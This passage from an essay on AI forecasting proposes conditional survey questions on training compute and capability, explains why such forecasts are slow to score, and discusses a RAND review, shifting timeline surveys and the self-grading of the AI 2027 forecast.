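A better survey would ask for the chance that training compute passes some level, and for two forecasts of capability, one if it does and one if it doesn't. Researchers could immediately check the answers for consistency. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of passing the level, and a 60% chance of an ECI above 190 if compute passes it and 20% if it doesn't. The overall chance of an ECI above 190 has to be 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36%. If the forecaster separately gave 20% for that overall chance, they would need to revise at least one of their answers.

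Only the forecast for the condition that occurs can be scored, so the record would build up slowly. Detecting a missing correlation of 0.5 takes about 25 independent forecasts even with the best test in the previous section. That would take 25 years with a yearly survey, or a little over six years with a quarterly survey of three-month forecasts. The condition also has to be observable, and leading developers rarely disclose training compute, so the question should name a published estimate and a date for reading it.

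In a RAND review, Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field lacks both resolved forecasts for calibration and independent checks of its influential models. *Situational Awareness a Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) marks four of eight major predictions from a 2024 essay as open or too early to judge.

The RAND review also treats the shift towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models as a stronger signal because it considers the methods independent. That probably overstates the signal's strength, since people using all three follow the same benchmark results and company announcements. The shifts are still large. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year, to 2047. But changing how the question is framed can move such estimates by 10 to 15 years, and a revision doesn't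 show whether the old or new forecast is accurate.

Sarma and colleagues want institutions independent of the AI companies to compare predictions with outcomes systematically. *AI 2027* shows why someone other than the forecaster should grade forecasts. To its credit, *AI 2027* published its predictions and calculations and gave itself an unflattering score, but it also chose the weights and decided which predictions to drop.
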